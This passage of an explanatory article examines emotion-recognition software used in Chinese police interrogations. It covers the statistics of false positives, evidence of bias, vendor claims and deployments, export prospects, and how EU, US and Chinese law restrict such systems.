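Suppose Miaodong's 80 per cent were real and meant that the software was right about 80 per cent of guilty people and 80 per cent of innocent ones. If 20 people in a group of 1,000 were guilty, the software would flag 16 of them and miss four. It would also wrongly flag 20 per cent of the 980 innocent people, or 196. Only about 7.5 per cent of the 212 people it flagged would be guilty.

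This follows from Bayes' rule, which determines how far evidence should shift the odds. Before the test, the odds of guilt are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The system flags guilty people four times as often as innocent ones (80 per cent against 20), so a flag multiplies the odds by four. They become 4 to 49, still far from even.

The result depends heavily on who is in the group and on how the system treats innocent people, as these invented cases show:

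| Hypothetical group of 1,000 | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of those flagged who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 guilty, system right 80% of the time | 16 | 196 | 7.5% |
| 200 guilty, system right 80% of the time | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 20 guilty, system flags 80% of the guilty and 60% of the innocent | 16 | 588 | 2.6% |
| 20 guilty, system flags 90% of everyone | 18 | 882 | 2% |

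A flag is more likely to be right if police already have good reason to suspect the people they test, as in the case with 200 guilty people, but even then half of those flagged are innocent. If the system flags nearly everyone, the share of guilty people among those flagged is almost the same as in the whole group, so police learn almost nothing from a flag.

The error rate may also differ between ethnic groups. A technical director at Alpha Hawkeye said that race does not influence its system, but there is evidence of racial bias in other products. The researcher Lauren Rhue ran photographs of basketball players through two commercial programs. Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii, rated black players' faces as twice as angry as white players', and Microsoft's program rated them as three times as angry. Nobody has published a comparable test on Uyghur faces, so the direction and size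 of any error are unknown.

### Fear in the interrogation room

If the engineer's software worked as an emotion detector, its pie chart should have shown a lot of red for anyone in a restraint chair, guilty or innocent. This is close to the hypothetical case in which the system flags 90 per cent of people. Better emotion recognition would not fix this, because a correct reading of emotion would still lead to a wrong conclusion about guilt.

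Psychologists call a related mistake the Othello error, after Shakespeare's character, who takes his wife's distress as proof of infidelity. A truthful person who fears not being believed can show the same signs as a liar. According to ARTICLE 19, Chinese security researchers know about false positives but often blame them on suspects who fake emotions. Customs officials in Wenzhou, however, acknowledged that the anxiety and fatigue of travel can affect micro-expressions, and being locked in a chair must affect them more.

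A proponent could answer that the software should compare each person's reactions across questions. If a detainee is equally frightened throughout, the chair explains the constant fear, and only a jump at a particular question counts as evidence. A 2014 paper from the People's Public Security University of China described a similar method for human observers. Investigators would mention names and objects connected with a crime, watch for a micro-expression, and treat whatever prompted it as a clue.

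This design is better than a single chart for a whole session, but it has a similar weakness. An innocent suspect usually knows which question is dangerous and is likely to react to it. The method works best when the question includes a detail that only the culprit could recognise, such as an unpublished fact about the weapon. In Xinjiang, where people came under suspicion for wearing a veil or applying for a passport, there was often no such detail to test.

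### Using the score only as a lead

Vendors can say that the software makes no decisions. The interrogation platform from CM Cross, one of ten public security companies listed by ARTICLE 19, rates a person's tension as "normal", "moderate attention" or "additional inspection suggested", which leaves the decision to an officer. Two researchers at Sichuan Police College argued that automated checks on the road into Tibet would be fairer to travellers because they would be quicker and officers would stop fewer people.

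Whether a weak lead is acceptable depends on what happens to the people it wrongly implicates. Some governments would accept delaying 196 innocent travellers for five minutes each with a bag search to catch 16 smugglers. But in a police station where former detainees describe beatings, further questioning can do serious harm. It can also make the tool look more accurate than it is, because an officer who believes the chart may press harder until the suspect confesses, and the confession then seems to confirm the chart.

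The software can be useful to an interrogator even if it doesn't work. Axios pointed out that people who think a machine is watching them may change their behaviour, whether or not it tracks emotions as advertised. A suspect who believes the camera can detect lies might confess to end the scrutiny, and an innocent one might do the same because arguing with a machine seems hopeless.

Police can also use an invalid score to justify something they already wanted to do. Officers in the SPOT programme told the New York Times that colleagues pulled aside people whose looks they disliked, including black passengers with expensive clothes or jewellery. The programme's list of suspicious behaviours let them record these stops as security work. Similarly, a police officer in Xinjiang who had already decided to send someone to a detention centre could point to the red part of the chart, and the detainee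 would have no way to prove it wrong.

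## Whether the technology is spreading and what the law restricts

Reports published since the broadcast describe emotion monitoring in a Chinese prison and a drug rehabilitation centre, and several companies now say Chinese police use their products. None of these reports describes the technology being used in Xinjiang, and much of the information comes from the companies.

### Use inside China

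Panyu Prison in Guangzhou, in southern China, introduced a facial-recognition roll call that flagged prisoners who supposedly showed anger, so that a psychologist could intervene. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. Their account is evidence that the technology has been used and not just marketed, but it does not give a start date, the number of prisoners or an error rate. The roll call may be older than the *Panorama* film, and it could have been a short trial or a daily routine.

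A compulsory drug rehabilitation centre in Wuhan disclosed that it used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to plan treatment. Its platform alerts staff when certain people show "abnormal emotional fluctuations". DeepSeek was founded in 2023, so this system is newer than the 2021 broadcast. The centre said the platform drew on files, records of conversations and behavioural data, but it did not mention reading faces.

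The closest match to the engineer's account is a system that Lianxin Technology showed at a police equipment exhibition in Beijing in June 2026, which Zhang covered for the South China Morning Post. The system links cameras to a large language model. According to the company's brochure, a person looks at the camera for eight to 12 seconds, and the system then assesses their emotional stability, personality and risk of committing a crime. The company said in the brochure that this could help police with interrogations and with deciding whom to detain.

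Lianxin said more than 30 police stations across China had deployed the system. If so, the product is well past the demonstration stage. But Zhang's report does not name a station or cite a contract, and a company could count a free trial as a deployment. Lianxin also said it had based its model on 80 million human samples, but that figure does not show whether anyone checked the crime predictions against what people later did.

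Another exhibitor, Anhui Wuyu Security Technology, uses cameras to measure how facial skin reflects different wavelengths of light, and infers a person's physical and psychological condition from changes in the blood. The company's website lists users in more than 20 provinces and cities, including public security agencies and border inspection stations, but does not show how often they use the equipment.

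Tiandy, the company that sold police an interrogation table with restraint chairs, demonstrated a camera that measures the heart rate and blood pressure of up to six people in about ten seconds. Tiandy claimed the camera was more than 90 per cent accurate and recommended it for interrogation waiting areas. The camera marks abnormal readings in yellow or red. As described, it does not recognise emotions, but an officer could easily mistake a red reading for a sign of guilt. The system can also warn of a medical emergency or flag an officer who interrogates someone alone, which could protect detainees.

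Vendors were also selling emotion recognition for other kinds of detention. At the same fair in 2024, Beijing Tongfang Shenhuo United Technology offered a system that analyses more than 20 facial expressions to assess a detainee's mood, according to The Star's *AI-enabled ‘covert’ detention monitoring cameras, drone disrupters headline China police gear fair* (2024). The system's main market was the anti-corruption agencies, which can hold officials and other state employees for up to six months without a lawyer and ordered about 26,000 such detentions in 2023. In its brochure, the company said the system would warn of suicide risk and described the equipment as "covert and unknown to the monitored person".

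There is plenty of marketing for emotion recognition and some evidence of its use, but neither the ASPI study nor the exhibition reports cite a purchase contract. Ryan and colleagues write that China's most intrusive surveillance began in Xinjiang and spread to mostly Han Chinese areas. Emotion recognition may have spread the same way, but the cases in Guangzhou and Wuhan do not show that it did.

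Officers might treat an emotion score as they were told to treat results from Xinjiang's police data platform. Early versions of the platform wrongly classified some people as high-risk, and police had orders to follow it without question. If officers are not allowed to disagree with the emotion software either, calling it advisory makes little difference.

### Whether Chinese firms export it

Taipei Times (2021) reported that ARTICLE 19 feared surveillance systems worldwide could incorporate the kind of technology on sale in China. Chinese companies had already sold cameras and policing platforms to many countries, and adding software to an existing camera network may cost fairly little. Two of the biggest exporters, Huawei and Hikvision, were working on emotion recognition. In 2017 Huawei had invited research proposals on detecting emotions from dialogue, from speech and from several signals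 at once.

Yet ARTICLE 19 also found that none of the companies it studied appeared to have immediate plans to export. This is the best evidence against the fear that the technology will spread, but it is nearly six years old and mostly concerns small start-ups, and a single foreign order could change their plans. Press coverage of EmoKit, the company with the police pilot in Qujing, had already suggested that Yunnan, the province where Qujing is located, was well placed for exports to South and Southeast Asia.

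No confirmed sale of a Chinese emotion-recognition system to a foreign police force is publicly known. The closest case involves Alpha Hawkeye, the company behind the railway station trials. It allegedly supplied its technology for counter-terrorism to countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme and attracted interest from security departments in five Southeast Asian countries. ARTICLE 19 found no further public evidence of this.

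Later reports have done little to change this. Indonesia expressed interest in Chinese police equipment at the 2026 exhibition, especially counter-terrorism gear, but Zhang mentions no interest in emotion recognition. Ryan and colleagues call China the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology and doubt that its newer systems will stay in the country. Their forecast is reasonable, but camera exports don't show that anyone has bought emotion-recognition software. Such a sale could also be hard to spot, because a supplier might add the function in an update to cameras that a city already owns.

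The technology can spread without Chinese exports. *How AI-Powered Emotional Surveillance Can Threaten Personal Autonomy and Democracy* (Uguz, 2025) mentions a trial that Transport for London ran at Underground stations, partly to prevent crime. An American start-up's brain-scanning headbands, meant to detect inattentive pupils, were being tested on thousands of schoolchildren in China.

### What the European Union bans

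The EU's AI Act prohibits some uses of emotion recognition and regulates the rest. Article 5 bans the sale or use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a call centre, which may not use webcams to track its employees' anger.

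The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025. A year after the ban took effect, no authority had announced any action over the Act's prohibited practices, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

The Act does not ban police use as such. Its list of high-risk systems, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes emotion recognition "in so far as" other EU or national law permits it. The list also includes police AI that works as "polygraphs or similar tools". The engineer's system would probably fall into both categories. Its supplier would have to document the system, manage its risks, allow for human oversight and declare its accuracy.

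These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A police force that bought an emotion-recognition system now could therefore use it for more than three years before the high-risk rules applied.

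Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required people to be told when an emotion-recognition system is analysing them. But the Act exempts systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime, so a suspect in a police station may never be told.

The Act also prohibits predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, a ban that may matter more to police. The Bundesnetzagentur gives the example of police who rely only on biometric data, such as facial features, with no human assessment of verifiable facts. Lianxin's system, which scores a person's crime risk after viewing their face for a few seconds, seems very close to that. But the Act allows software to support a human assessment already based on facts linked to a crime, so a European police force could still try to defend an emotion score as one input among several.

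The Act's definitions leave other gaps. It defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, but its ban for workplaces and schools mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* concludes that the ban is therefore narrower than the definition. A camera like Tiandy's, which reports a pulse and leaves the interpretation to an officer, might not count as emotion recognition. The European Commission's guidance discusses a similar case, in which software transcribes police interviews and flags changes in tone without judging truthfulness. The Commission advises checking whether a particular use counts as emotion recognition.

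The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, five weeks before *Panorama* aired its report, so the programme did not prompt the law. The draft already classed police systems for detecting emotions as high-risk.

### A complete ban or rules for each use

ARTICLE 19 wants governments to ban the design, development, sale and use of emotion recognition. It argues that the science is discredited and that the technology is incompatible with human rights, so better software would not solve the problem. It also wants governments to act early, because campaigns against facial recognition gained strength only after the cameras were widespread.

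The scientific part of this argument overstates the case. The link between faces and feelings is weak but real, and a ban based on the technology never working would be hard to defend if it improved. Uguz gives a stronger reason, which is that even an accurate system would expose thoughts people are entitled to keep private. Using such a system in an interrogation comes close to making suspects give evidence against themselves.

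Supporters of regulating each use separately can point to people whom a complete ban would harm. Affectiva began with a device that helped autistic people read others' emotions. Its co-founder, Rosalind Picard, told an interviewer that China's use of the technology worried her deeply, but she wanted safeguards and did not call for a ban. The AI Act's exception for medical purposes, such as therapy, follows the same reasoning.

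The case for regulating police use is that officers already judge suspects by their demeanour. Software, unlike an officer's hunch, at least leaves a record that a court could examine. If the technology doesn't work, a supplier should also struggle to meet the Act's accuracy requirements.

But a high accuracy score may mean only that the software agrees with the people who labelled the videos. A record is also useful only if the defence can see how the software produced it. In Shanghai, prosecutors use an AI system to help decide on arrests and detention. Ryan and colleagues report that two academics with inside access found that prosecutors told defendants what the system recommended but did not fully disclose its data, models or accuracy.

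The EU's reasons for its ban support extending it to police custody. The Act's preamble, which DATUREX reproduces, cites the intrusiveness of the systems and the imbalance of power at work and in education. A detainee has much less power than an employee, who can resign. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to ban emotion recognition in law enforcement and border management as well, but the final Act left that out.

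A ban limited to custody, interrogation and border checks would cover the most dangerous uses and still allow medical ones. Its safety exception would have to be narrow, because vendors could relabel interrogation tools as safety equipment. Beijing Tongfang Shenhuo, for example, sold its hidden cameras partly as a way to prevent suicides.

### Export controls and sanctions

The AI Act covers foreign companies that sell AI in the EU, but not a Chinese company's sales to police in China. Export controls can have some effect on those sales, because Chinese suppliers may need foreign parts or software.

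The EU's export rules cover "cyber-surveillance items", meaning products specially designed to monitor people covertly through data from information and telecommunication systems. Exporters must notify the authorities if they know that such a product is intended for internal repression or serious human rights violations, even if it is not on the EU's control list. The authorities then decide whether the export needs a licence.

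The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) explicitly mention emotion recognition. Under the guidelines, the export rules do not automatically cover it, but they could cover software that can monitor or analyse stored video if its makers specially designed it for covert surveillance. The rules do not cover ordinary video cameras in public spaces, although they might cover a whole system that combines cameras with AI.

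The engineer's account does not fit this test well. A man strapped into a chair three metres from a camera can probably see it, so a European company selling such a system to Xinjiang could argue that the surveillance was not covert. The authorities could reply that surveillance also counts as covert in some cases where the person does not know what the data are used for. Beijing Tongfang Shenhuo's brochure would fit the test more easily, because the guidelines treat marketing a product for covert surveillance as a warning sign. The EU adopted the underlying regulation on 20 May 2021, six days before the broadcast, so the film did not influence that law either.

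In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations on its Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang, including the region's public security bureau, the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, and the voice-recognition company iFlytek. The department added Tiandy in December 2022. Companies need a licence to supply listed organisations with American goods or technology, including some products made abroad with American components.

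These restrictions can make a Chinese supplier's equipment more expensive or worse, but they do not prohibit the supplier from selling to Chinese police. An iFlytek subsidiary was still maintaining the Shanghai prosecutors' system in August 2025, and Tiandy was demonstrating its camera to police buyers in Beijing three and a half years after its listing. Many of the small companies that specialise in emotion recognition may be able to do without American parts.

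### Chinese law

Only Chinese law directly governs a sale by a Chinese company to Chinese police. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, restricts how organisations handle biometric data. An October 2020 draft, which ARTICLE 19 examined, allowed the use of images from surveillance equipment only for public security, unless the person consented or another law provided otherwise. The final law kept public security as a permitted purpose, and police can easily say that an interrogation serves it. The law also covers state bodies, but they need not inform people when notice would interfere with their duties.

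China also regulates AI models, but with different aims. Ryan and colleagues describe its registration system as a way to keep politically unacceptable models from the public, so registration is not evidence that a model works. Lianxin said that it had registered its psychological model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, but that doesn't show that the model's crime-risk scores correctly identify dangerous people.

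Chinese criminal procedure prohibits forcing anyone to prove their own guilt. EmoKit markets software that reads suspects' faces when they refuse to talk. According to ARTICLE 19, the company treated the stricter standards for evidence and investigations as a "market pain point" and argued that local police urgently needed new technology to solve cases in time.
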